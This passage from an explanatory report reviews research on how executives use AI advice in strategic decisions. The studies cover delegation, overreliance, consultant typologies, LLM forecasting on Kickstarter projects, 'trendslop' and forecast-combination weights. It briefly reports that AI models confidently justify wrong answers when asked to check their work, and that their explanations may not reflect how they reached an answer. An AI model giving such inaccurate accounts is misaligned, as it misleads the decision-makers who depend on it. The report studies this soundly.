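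Managers did shift risk, but mostly onto people. Aschauer and colleagues argue that a scapegoat works only if the manager's superiors accept that it can bear responsibility, and that managers doubt their superiors would accept this about a machine. The exception was an AI that managers perceived as socially competent, which the researchers measured by how comfortable managers felt interacting with it. Among managers who could blame the AI, those who rated its social competence low changed its forecast by 6.85 per cent, while those who rated it high changed the forecast by only 4.48 per cent and made larger errors.

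The evidence is thin because only 23 managers were in the group that could blame a human, and the difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Still, the result suggests that Meissner and Keding's warning may apply better to today's AI than to the systems they had in mind. The forecasting experiment used a specialised tool, whereas a conversational assistant can explain its recommendation politely and at length, and executives may find it easier to treat as an adviser who shares the responsibility.

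### AI advice compared with human advice

A companion experiment did compare AI advice with human advice. In *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave 150 senior executives a vignette about investing in research and development. The executives trusted the AI advice more than the human advice. AI advice also had a positive effect on their choices and led them to rate the quality of the decision more highly.

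This contradicts earlier research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms people. Keding and Meissner found two explanations for the effect. Executives trusted the AI more as an adviser, and they believed the decision process was more structured when AI was involved. For example, a board that hears "the system analysed the options" may assume that it compared all of them systematically, though nobody has checked.

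Keding and Meissner call the effect overreliance, but comparing AI with human advice does not by itself establish that. Executives who give more weight to AI than to an equally good human adviser may be relying too much on the AI or too little on the human. The vignette has no outcome that could show which, and a higher rating of decision quality shows only that the decision seemed better to the person who made it.

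Aschauer and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in how much managers trusted the human and the AI adviser. The managers had seen five years of the adviser's forecasts alongside actual sales before rating it. Perhaps it matters less whether advice comes from a person or an AI once people can see how good the advice has been. Executives making strategic decisions rarely have such a record, so they would rely more on their assumptions about AI.

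### The error that interactors make

Interactors weigh the AI's advice against their own view and treat it as one tool among many. Meissner and Keding name no error that interactors are prone to, but weighing advice gives an executive a lot of freedom to accept the parts she likes. Aschauer and colleagues cite a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, which found that people use advice more when it confirms their prejudices. A chief executive who is fond of the sensor project might quote the AI's growth forecast in her board paper and dismiss its warning about price because "it doesn't know our customers". She may sincerely believe that she was balanced, because she considered both points.

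Interactors can also question a wrong AI recommendation and still end up accepting it. The best evidence comes from a later study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, which observed what people did with AI instead of asking them about it. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the researchers gave 244 junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company. Participants had to recommend one brand for strategic investment in a memo to the chief executive, a task that had a correct answer, unlike Meissner and Keding's vignette. They could use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model however they liked, and the researchers recorded every exchange.

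In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) sort the consultants by who chose what needed doing and who worked out how to do it.

Cyborgs, 60 per cent of the total, chose the tasks themselves but gave the AI a large part in carrying them out. They went back and forth with it throughout, giving it personas, breaking the problem into pieces and challenging its answers. Centaurs, 14 per cent, kept control of both choosing the tasks and carrying them out, and used AI for narrow jobs. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators, 27 per cent, gave up control of both. They typically pasted all the data into one prompt, and 44 per cent of them submitted the AI's answer unchanged.

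Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often. Cyborgs were less accurate, though their memos were about as persuasive as the centaurs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. Some cyborgs had asked the AI to check its own work and accepted a wrong answer because it came with a confident justification. They were engaged, critical users who did what most guides to AI recommend. Discussing a recommendation with the AI that produced it is therefore a weak check for an interactor, because the AI can justify a mistake as fluently as a sound conclusion.

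The two typologies overlap only in part. Self-automators resemble delegators, although the consultants may have been saving effort, whereas the executives were avoiding blame. Sceptics have no clear counterpart. Cyborgs and centaurs would both count as interactors, since both combine AI with their own judgement, but they differed in accuracy. This suggests that "interactor" is too broad a category, because it covers both executives who do the core analysis themselves and consult AI on particular points, and executives who let the AI do the analysis and then question it.

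The study doesn't establish that every executive should become a centaur. The consultants chose their own way of working, so perhaps the better analysts preferred to do the analysis themselves and would have scored well with any method. The centaurs were also only 14 per cent of the 244 consultants, or about 34 people. The ranking depends on the AI too. GPT-4 was wrong often enough for independent analysis to improve accuracy, but with a model that nearly always found the right brand, self-automators could be as accurate as anyone.

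The consultants were also preparing a recommendation for somebody else, so their task was closer to the job of the pump maker's strategy director than to that of its chief executive. Even a sceptical chief executive could therefore end up following AI by acting on a self-automator's memo. Candelon and colleagues note that a company's edit and acceptance rates may not show this, since they can be the same for someone who argued with the AI for hours and someone who took its first answer.

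### Whether executives stay one type

Labels like "sceptic" and "delegator" suggest lasting traits, and in ESCP Business School's account of the research, Keding states that people do not change their decision-making styles when AI is involved. The experiment could not test this, because each executive faced only one decision and all of them had an AI recommendation. Support for the claim comes from older research on decision-making styles, which the 2021 article cites for the view that people respond consistently across tasks and situations.

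Other evidence suggests that reliance on AI changes with circumstances. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research on how people who forecast product demand respond to traditional and AI-based systems. They adjusted the systems' forecasts less as the algorithms improved, which would be unexpected if they had a fixed tendency to resist or defer. They also reacted more strongly to an error when it came from an AI system. Aschauer and colleagues cite work by Castelo and others showing that people are more averse to algorithms on tasks that seem to call for subjective judgement. In their own experiment, excusing managers from writing a justification of at least 200 characters changed how far they followed a human adviser.

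Both views can be right if style affects how much an executive relies on AI compared with her colleagues, while the task affects how much all of them rely on it. The pump maker's finance chief might always defer to AI less than the sales chief does. Both might still accept its forecast of spare-parts demand with little scrutiny, but spend weeks questioning its advice on entering the Brazilian market. Someone who saw the finance chief make only the spare-parts decision would call her a delegator.

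If reliance varies like this, it makes more sense to classify ways of using AI than to classify people. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a theoretical paper, ranks strategies that a user can choose before knowing whether the AI's output is reliable. They range from the most reflective to "instrumental delegation", in which the user accepts the output by default and looks closely only when an error becomes obvious. The same executive could sensibly delegate a routine forecast and choose a more reflective strategy for an acquisition. The Digital Data Design Institute similarly suggests that the most valuable professional may be one who can switch between the cyborg, centaur and self-automator modes.

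The technology has also changed since Meissner and Keding published their study in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Their executives received a recommendation that they could not question. Executives can now ask an AI assistant for its assumptions, have it argue the opposite case or give it a fact it has missed. This could turn some sceptics into interactors, since part of their objection was that they could not see how the AI reached its recommendation. However, an assistant's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, and the cyborgs' experience shows that a convincing explanation can make matters worse.

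Nobody seems to have published a replication of the three types, though other writers have adopted them. *The Human Factor in AI Safety* (2022), for instance, applies them to knowledge workers in general and uses them to discuss how people contribute to accidents with AI, but doesn't test whether the types hold outside the original group of senior executives. In related ongoing work at the University of Zurich, *The Role of AI and Human–AI Ensembles in Strategic Decision Making* describes field experiments on whether tailoring AI systems to people's information-processing styles affects their willingness to work with AI and their performance in strategic settings.

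A direct test of the typology would give each executive a series of decisions. The AI would recommend some investments, advise against others, and give no advice on a few. If the executives who followed its advice to invest also followed its advice not to, across different kinds of decision, there would be good reason to call them delegators.

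## How good AI advice is on strategic questions

Whether executives should follow AI on a strategic decision depends first on how good its advice is, and researchers have only recently begun to measure that. Their results also lag behind the technology. The journal *Strategy Science* has accepted two experiments on managers who used AI for strategy, and both used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 and has since followed with several newer ones.

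### What an executive receives

Suppose the pump maker's chief executive gives an AI assistant ten years of sales figures and a two-page description of the sensor project, then asks whether to go ahead. Within minutes she has an overview of the market, options with arguments for and against each, a rough financial projection and a recommendation. The text is fluent and well organised, and looks much like a report that would take consultants weeks to write.

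AI advice on strategy is strongest in the range of options it offers. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, Wu (2025) compared traditional scenario-planning workshops with ones that used AI, in a study of 32 managers at three Taiwanese companies. In such workshops, managers imagine several possible futures and work out how to respond to each. The workshop with AI produced a wider range of options, and managers found it more efficient. These results are weak evidence of quality, since a longer list of options may contain more bad ones.

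The advice is weakest on matters that nobody has written down. An assistant cannot account for the head of engineering's plan to resign, or the largest customer's dislike of being monitored, unless someone mentions it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) sets out and then tests a deeper objection from some strategy scholars. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind these assistants, learn from existing text. The critics argue that they can therefore recombine familiar patterns but cannot originate a new theory of what makes a business succeed. If no pump maker has ever sold failure predictions, for example, there is little past evidence on how customers will respond. The objection is weaker for a decision with many precedents, such as opening a sales office in a neighbouring country.

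### Forecasts that can be scored and judgements that cannot

The pump maker also sells thousands of replacement seals a month. A predictive model forecasts each month's sales, and when the month ends the company sees how far off the forecast was. After two years it has 24 monthly forecast errors for each type of seal and can compare the model's accuracy with that of its own planners. Share trading gives even faster feedback. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, note that algorithms overtook human traders because trading relies on numbers that computers process easily. Strategists mostly work with open-ended text, such as market reports and memos, which computers handled poorly until language models arrived.

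A language model can be good with text and still be poor at forecasting numbers. *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, an article on the finance site Risk.net from around the time of GPT-5's release in 2025, reports that many experiments suggest these models are ill-suited to time series, which are sequences of figures over time, such as inflation or share prices. An executive who wants to forecast next month's seal sales should use a statistical model, which her AI assistant may be able to run for her.

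Unlike the seal forecasts, the sensor decision will not build up a record of errors. If an assistant gives the project a 70 per cent chance of success and it fails, the forecast may still have been right, since three in ten such projects should fail. Only many similar forecasts can show whether projects rated at 70 per cent succeed about that often. Some researchers therefore have experts rate the advice instead, while others study small ventures whose results are known within weeks.

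### From expert opinion to real outcomes

Early studies tested whether models judge strategies as experts do. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim found a 52 per cent correlation between a model's evaluations of start-up pitches and those of venture capitalists. Doshi, Bell, Mirzayev and Vanneste (2025) compared models' evaluations of 60 business models with those of human experts. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this comparison, a single AI evaluation could be erratic and biased, but the combined judgement of many was reliable. Both studies used models from before 2025, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. Asking more than once may still be useful, because an executive who asks once cannot tell whether a second attempt would have given the opposite advice.

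A language model can agree with experts and still be wrong. For example, a venture capitalist and a model might both wrongly favour founders who used to work at famous companies. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde raised this objection and designed a test that avoids it, using 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in late 2025. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers publicly recorded every prediction before the outcomes were known.

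Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which of two projects would raise more money. It compared every possible pair of the 30 projects in both orders, and the researchers turned these 870 comparisons into a ranking. They also recruited 346 people with managerial experience, who judged three pairs each, and combined their choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without AI, while on camera.

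Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. It put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order. The larger GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The best investor scored 0.45 and ordered 67 per cent of pairs correctly. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19, and the worst investor did about as well as guessing.

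This is the best available evidence that models can judge new ventures well, but it is weaker evidence that they do so better than people. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). The investors were also MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as banking and private equity, not veteran venture capitalists.

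The result also depends on how success is measured. The projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926, so an investor mainly needs to find the few big winners. The researchers calculated how much each evaluator's top five projects raised as a share of what the actual top five raised. The managers' combined ranking scored 85 per cent, about the same as the leading models, while the best investor scored only 50 per cent. The managers had apparently recognised the outstanding projects even though they ranked the mediocre ones inaccurately.

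Performance also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 ranked near the bottom of the models, despite doing well on most general tests. A company that picks its assistant by reputation may therefore not get the one that judges ventures best. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking does not show which to choose today.

Of the pump maker's decisions, the tournament most resembles screening two hundred outside technologies from short descriptions. It is less informative about the sensor project, whose success depends on whether the company can hire software engineers and on what its rivals do next. Kickstarter backers decide within weeks, and the forecaster has little effect on how much they pledge. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde say their test leaves out both a company's own execution and its competitors' reactions.

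### The Aristotle experiment

Executives usually want help with their own plans rather than a ranking of other people's. Camuffo and colleagues tested giving this help through an ordinary chatbot and through Aristotle, a system from Bocconi University in Milan in which several AI assistants with separate roles work together. Aristotle is based on a school of thought that treats a strategy as a theory about cause and effect, which managers should state explicitly, test and revise.

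The full system has ten assistants, but the experiment used three. One passed each request to the right assistant, another proposed theories, and the third explained and coached. All three ran on GPT-4o, as did the ordinary chatbot, so any difference between the system and the chatbot came from their design.

In December 2024, the researchers recruited managers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and kept 976 after removing careless respondents. Participants watched a three-minute video on theory-based strategy, then wrote at least 250 words explaining how they would build a profitable technology start-up that halves restaurant food waste within five years. A good answer gave a chain of causes, for example that better demand forecasts reduce over-ordering, which cuts waste and raises margins. Participants also estimated their plan's chance of success and rated their confidence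 in it.

Everyone then revised their plan, either alone, with the ordinary chatbot or with Aristotle. Both AI groups saw the same chat window under the name "Aristotle", so the name could not cause a difference between them. Two experts, who did not know which group a plan came from, rated all 1,952 original and revised plans. The table shows how much more each AI group's results changed than the no-AI group's. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AI had no effect.

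| Measure | Ordinary GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 percentage points (p = 0.057) | +3.3 percentage points (p < 0.001) |
| Manager's own confidence, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 (p = 0.001) | +0.23 (p < 0.001) |
| Quality according to experts, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 (p = 0.006) | −0.03 (p = 0.70) |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 percentage points (p = 0.002) | −0.9 percentage points (p = 0.64) |
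| Quality according to AI models, from 1 to 5 | +0.10 (p < 0.001) | +0.04 (p = 0.11) |

The ordinary chatbot improved the expert-rated quality of the plans by about a fifth of a standard deviation, based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors. This is conventionally considered a small effect. Aristotle made managers more optimistic but did not improve their plans on average. Before any help, managers had already given their plans a 63 per cent chance of success on average. Those who revised their plans alone also raised their estimates, by about five percentage points.

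Aristotle seemed to help the 184 participants with at least ten years of managerial experience. Experts rated the plans of those who used it 0.42 points higher than the plans of those who worked without AI (p = 0.046). The 113 participants with doctorates became much more optimistic with Aristotle, raising their own estimates by 8.4 points, but the quality of their plans did not clearly improve. Of those with doctorates who used Aristotle, 64 per cent asked it only one question, compared with 34 per cent of those who used the ordinary chatbot. Perhaps they recognised the academic style of reasoning and took the first answer as sound.

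Camuffo and colleagues conclude that a system must suit its users, and that experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation". But experienced managers who used Aristotle became 0.39 points more confident than those without AI, a larger rise than in the sample as a whole. The claim about confidence holds only if "inflation" means confidence that rises without any improvement in the plan.

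The subgroup results are also fragile. The researchers tested two AI tools on eight outcomes in each of these two subgroups. With 32 tests, one or two results would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. Among experienced managers, the ordinary chatbot's gain of 0.20 points was not clearly different from Aristotle's. Camuffo and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and they deliberately made it hard for Aristotle to succeed by using a simple task and a reduced version of the system. Purpose-built systems for strategy could therefore still prove useful, but these results give a company little reason to pay for one yet.

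The experiment also tested how well AI can stand in for expert judges. Two newer models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each rated every plan ten times. Their average scores for the original plans correlated at 0.74 with the experts' scores, so the models and the experts ranked the plans in a broadly similar order. But the models seldom gave the same mark as the experts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was only about 0.1. On this evidence, the pump maker could learn something by having AI rank five drafts of its strategy, but it could learn little from a mark of four out of five for a single draft.

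### Strategy under time pressure

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) tested whether AI helps people in a hurry predict a venture's success. Their 348 participants, also from Prolific, had all held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. Each watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter products, listed the pros and cons of each as an investor would, and chose the one they expected to do better. Vitaloop, a water bottle with a filter, had raised its money, delivered on time and reached the shops. Tidee, a charging and storage device for power sockets, had done none of these.

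Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, one for each combination of time limit and AI access. Two groups had only three minutes per product and 20 seconds to choose. The groups with AI access could consult a chatbot based on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had transcripts of the videos and instructions to supply pros and cons from them.

AI made people's analysis broader but shallower. Without a time limit, it raised the average number of categories they covered, such as costs or market size, from 4.1 to 9.4, but reduced the average number of points in each category from 2.4 to 1.6. Matters other than customers, including operations and funding, made up 42 per cent of the points from people using AI, compared with 17 per cent for those without it. With a time limit, AI raised the number of categories only from 3.2 to 4.2.

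The wider analysis did not clearly improve the choice. Without a time limit, 66 per cent of people with AI picked Vitaloop, compared with 62 per cent of those without it. With a time limit, the figures were 65 and 54 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. AI users also felt more overloaded with information, felt less ownership of their analysis and remembered fewer of the points they had written. Those who had both AI and a time limit felt the most rushed, perhaps because questioning the chatbot and reading its answers took time.

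This is weak evidence that AI help is useless. Across the timed and untimed groups combined, 65 per cent of participants answered correctly with AI and 58 per cent without it. With samples of this size, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18. Everyone also judged the same pair of products, so the experiment measured foresight with a single question.

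The result is compatible with the models' success in the Kickstarter tournament because the tasks differed. Each model in the tournament had to weigh the evidence and commit to a prediction, whereas here the chatbot supplied considerations and the person had to decide which mattered. An assistant can probably list ten relevant points about the sensor project without helping the chief executive see that two of them are enough to decide it.

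### A trial on a real acquisition

Aristotle's developers have since designed a test that is closer to an executive's work. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their experiments in advance, in April and May 2026 at least 400 experienced managers in medical technology and biotechnology were to assess a real acquisition. They would use web search alone, or with either GPT-5.4 or Aristotle. The registry entry predates the trial and gives no results.

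The main measure of accuracy won't be available before the last quarter of 2028, because it depends on whether the acquired business meets, over 36 months, seven objectives set by the board. Managers estimate the probability that the acquisition will succeed, and the researchers calculate the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A manager who says 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the deal succeeds and 0.64 if it fails.

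Even then, all the forecasts will concern one deal. If the deal goes well, the more optimistic managers will get better scores, even if their reasoning was no better. In the food-waste experiment, both AI tools made people more optimistic. If the same happens here, AI will look helpful if the acquisition succeeds and harmful if it fails.

### The same advice for every company

Good advice has to fit the company that receives it. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested whether AI advice does. They put seven common strategic choices, each with two options, to leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral, and asked each model 50 times.

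The models overwhelmingly advised companies to differentiate their products rather than compete on cost, to use AI to assist staff rather than replace them, and to favour long-term over short-term performance. They differed much from each other only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones. Romasanta and colleagues call this preference for fashionable ideas "trendslop". They attribute it to training data in which words such as "differentiation" and "collaboration" have positive connotations and "commoditisation" does not. Business books' enthusiasm for using AI to assist staff fits this explanation, though the researchers did not test it directly.

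The researchers then tried to shift GPT-5's preferences. In more than 15,000 trials they varied the company, from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm, and how much detail they gave about it. This moved the share of fashionable answers by only 11 per cent on average, sometimes upwards. In another 15,000 trials they changed the wording of the request, for example by asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. On differentiation and augmentation, no change of wording reduced the share of fashionable answers by even 2 per cent. Answers on the other five choices shifted more, largely because the researchers had swapped the order of the options. An executive who asks "should we build the sensors or buy a start-up?" might therefore get different advice from one who mentions the start-up first.

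The researchers treat an even split between the options as neutral, but a strong leaning could be right. If differentiation suits most companies, a good adviser would recommend it most of the time. It is more troubling that the models' answers changed so little with the company's circumstances. But the article does not report how often the models recommended differentiation to a company that plainly should have competed on cost. Measuring that would require cases with a known best answer, which are rare in strategy.

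Forcing a choice between two options is also artificial, because executives can ask open questions. When the researchers let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended doing both, such as competing on quality and on cost at once. Strategy scholars have long warned that a company which pursues both may do neither well. The pump maker would need skilled engineers and expensive components to compete on quality, and a ruthless purchasing department to compete on cost.

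### Why shared advice is worth less

Advice that is sound for each company can still lose its value when every competitor receives it. Suppose the market for pump sensors will yield $60 million in profit before development costs, split equally among the companies that enter, and each entrant must spend $25 million on development. A single entrant makes $35 million. Two entrants make $5 million each, and three lose $5 million each. Three chief executives could therefore receive the same well-reasoned recommendation to enter and all lose money by following it. In practice they would probably lose more, because competition would also push prices down.

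An adviser could in principle allow for this by considering what rivals are likely to do. But if the rivals consult the same AI model, the model would also have to account for the advice it gives them. It might then need to advise some companies to enter and others to stay out, even though the decision looks the same from each company's position.

Companies that follow the same advice also share its mistakes. If one pump maker misjudges how much customers will pay for sensors, its competitors can profit from the error. But if they all rely on the same forecast, they may all build factories for a market that does not exist, leaving none with the money or the contrary opinion needed to do better.

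Wide access to good advice therefore changes where a company's advantage comes from. INSEAD Knowledge, the French business school's magazine, points out that everyone can get the efficiency gains from language models. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde expect advantage to move towards what goes into the prediction, such as private data or an unusual way of framing the problem, and what follows it, such as the ability to act quickly. For example, the pump maker can base a forecast on fault records from thousands of its own pumps, and its rivals cannot get that forecast by asking the same assistant.

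It is still unclear how far AI makes companies' strategies converge in practice. Kanis and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser's finding that stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more alike as a group. Yet in their own experiment, the pros and cons people listed with AI were further from the group's average than those listed without it. The way they measured similarity may partly explain this, since longer lists have more room to differ. The lists also concerned what people noticed about two products, whereas Romasanta and colleagues studied what a company should do.

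Convergence matters less for some decisions than for others. If every pump maker adopts the same improvement in workplace safety, none is worse off because the others did. Broad advice to differentiate also leaves room for variety, since one company might offer sensors and another quieter pumps. But if most companies follow it, fewer will compete on cost, and a company that sells plain, cheap pumps may face little competition. Romasanta and colleagues suggest asking the model for the strongest possible case for the unfashionable option. This could reveal that opportunity, but rivals can follow the same freely available advice.

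## How much weight to give the AI's view

The pump maker's chief executive expects to sell 100,000 sensors a year. An AI system forecasts 60,000. She respects the forecast but thinks she knows her customers better, so she puts 80,000 in the board paper.

Researchers who study advice describe such a compromise by its weight on advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that they move after seeing the advice:

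weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In thousands of sensors, her weight is (80 − 100) / (60 − 100), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its forecast. If the sensors break even at 70,000 a year, she would fund them at a weight of 0.5, which gives a forecast of 80,000, but drop them at a weight of 0.8, which gives 68,000.

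The measure requires a first estimate recorded before the advice arrives, and it becomes unreliable when that estimate is close to the advice. If the AI had forecast 98,000 and she had then settled on 90,000 for some other reason, the measure would give the AI's forecast a weight of 5.

### The best weight for two forecasts

A weight of 0.5 is overreliance if the AI deserved less and underreliance if it deserved more. Working out what it deserved takes three quantities: the typical size of the executive's errors (s_h), the typical size of the AI's errors (s_a), and the correlation between the two (r), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Suppose also that neither forecaster is biased, so that each one's errors average out to zero over many forecasts. If the AI gets a weight of w, the average squared error of the blend is

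w²·s_a² + (1 − w)²·s_h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w_a = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

Bates and Granger popularised the idea of combining forecasts in a 1969 paper, according to *Forecast combinations*, a review of the field by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022).

Suppose the executive's forecasts are typically off by 20,000 sensors and the AI's by 10,000. Measured in thousands of sensors, their squared errors are 400 and 100. If the errors are independent, the best weight for the AI's forecast is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the executive's. The blend's average squared error is then 0.64 × 100 + 0.04 × 400 = 80, so its typical error is about 8,900 sensors, which is lower than the AI's error alone.

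Giving the executive's estimate too much weight makes the combined estimate less accurate than the AI's alone. With an even split, the average squared error, working in thousands, is 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 400 = 125. That is a typical error of about 11,200, compared with 10,000 for the AI alone. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) claims that any weighted blend of two independent judgements will on average be more accurate than either alone, but this example contradicts it. When the errors are independent, an even split beats the AI alone only if the executive's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the AI's.

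### What an independent view is worth

The value of the executive's forecast depends heavily on whether she and the AI make the same mistakes. In the table, her typical error stays at 20,000 and the AI's at 10,000, and only the correlation between their errors changes.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the AI | Typical error of the best blend | Typical error of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
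| −0.25 | 0.75 | 7,900 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 8,900 | 11,200 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 9,700 | 12,200 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 13,200 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the AI's forecast should get all the weight, and the executive's adds nothing. In general, the less accurate forecast stops being useful once the correlation reaches the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which here is 10 / 20. The top row shows the ideal case, in which one forecaster tends to be too high when the other is too low. Wang and colleagues note that this rarely occurs, because forecasters usually work from overlapping information.

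An executive and an AI system often rely on the same sources. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about research, where human and machine judgements can be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. In the pump maker's case, the executive and the AI might have read the same trade report, which overstated how fast factories are adopting sensors.

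Suppose the company can ask one of two colleagues for a second forecast. The strategy director is typically off by 12,000 sensors, but she uses the same information as the AI, and her errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the AI's. The head of sales is typically off by 20,000, but he bases his forecast on conversations with customers, and his errors are independent of the AI's. If each forecast is given its best weight, adding the strategy director's reduces the typical error from 10,000 to about 9,980, while adding the head of sales's reduces it to about 8,900. His forecast helps more, despite being much less accurate than hers, because his errors are independent of the AI's.

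Reading the AI's answer first can destroy that value. If the chief executive sees 60,000 before thinking about the question, she may start from that figure and adjust it to 70,000, when she would otherwise have said 100,000. The board then sees two similar forecasts and thinks they confirm each other, though hers is largely a copy of the AI's. Someone who knew how far she had moved could work out her original view, but even she probably doesn't know. She may also skip the customer calls that would have led her to 100,000, and so never form an original view.

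*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual procedure, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with the researchers' own, in which a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated their procedure with more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake.

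The separate tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they switched to it only 34 per cent of the time, whereas the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. The tiebreaker did worse when the AI was wrong and the person had disagreed with it, rejecting the advice only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses.

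Some of the improvement may come from adding a second person rather than from independence, since the usual procedure involved only one. The tiebreaker also needs relevant knowledge. On a dataset of fake hotel reviews, which unaided people spotted barely better than by guessing, the separate procedure did worse than some versions of AI advice that came with explanations. For a strategic decision, a tiebreaker who has never dealt with the company's customers might be little better than a coin toss.

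### Why the inputs are rarely known

Executives seldom have enough data to estimate the formula's inputs reliably. Suppose the chief executive and the AI have each made ten comparable sales forecasts, more than most executives could assemble for a new product, and her errors were on average twice as large as the AI's. With so few forecasts, her true average error could plausibly be anywhere from one to four times the AI's. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the AI is then somewhere between 0.5 and 0.94. The correlation between their errors is just as uncertain. If it was 0.25 in those ten forecasts, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.76.

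By the time the company has ten results, the AI system will also have changed, perhaps several times, so the old version's errors may be little help in predicting the new version's.

Even professional forecasters with long records struggle to decide how much weight to give each forecast. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages have repeatedly matched or beaten sophisticated weighting schemes that should be better in theory. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) describes one reason, which is that if the best weight is one half, estimating it from limited data can only move the forecaster away from it. *Learning from Forecast Errors* (2020) adds that when the weights have to be estimated, the supposedly optimal blend may not even improve on the individual forecasts.

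An even split has a good case when nobody knows who is more accurate. If one forecaster is typically off by 10,000 and the other by 20,000, but the executive cannot tell which is which, picking one risks a typical error of 20,000. Averaging the two forecasts gives a typical error of 11,200. The case weakens once there is real evidence that one side is much better.

The formula also assumes that neither side is biased, but a chief executive who loves the sensor project is likely to overestimate sales consistently. If her forecasts are 30,000 too high on average, an even split adds 15,000 to the blended forecast. The arithmetic applies only to the numbers in a strategic decision, such as sales, costs and development time, not to the choice of what business to be in.

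### How much weight people actually give

Experiments have measured how far people move towards AI advice, though none of the three main ones described here recruited executives. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 employed adults in South Korea divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. They then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. A small bonus depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

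The researchers randomly gave participants one of two recommendations, both generated by OpenAI models from the same product data. The aggressive one put 30 per cent of the balance in a very risky product, and the cautious one put 5 per cent there. The average portfolios in the two groups differed by about 37 per cent of the distance between the recommendations, compared with 100 per cent if everyone had copied the advice. Because participants were assigned their advice at random, the advice must have caused this difference.

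Individually, 81 per cent of participants changed their portfolios, and those who did had an average weight on advice of 0.51. The average across all participants was 0.41, counting those who made no change as 0. A short explanation of the recommendation had no detectable effect on how far people followed it.

Like Meissner and Keding's investment vignette, this task had no right answer, so it cannot show whether people gave the AI too much or too little weight. The aggressive advice led to portfolios with higher expected returns and more risk, but no detectable change in return relative to risk. Twenty-seven per cent of participants believed their first portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3 per cent were right. However, they answered this question after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

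The models' advice also varied more than participants could see. The researchers had asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for one model and 16 times for the other.

Executives usually have several advisers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) studied how people combine advice from different sources. In their "City Manager Game", which was part of a university course assignment, 69 participants forecast things such as the number of applications for a city grant. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

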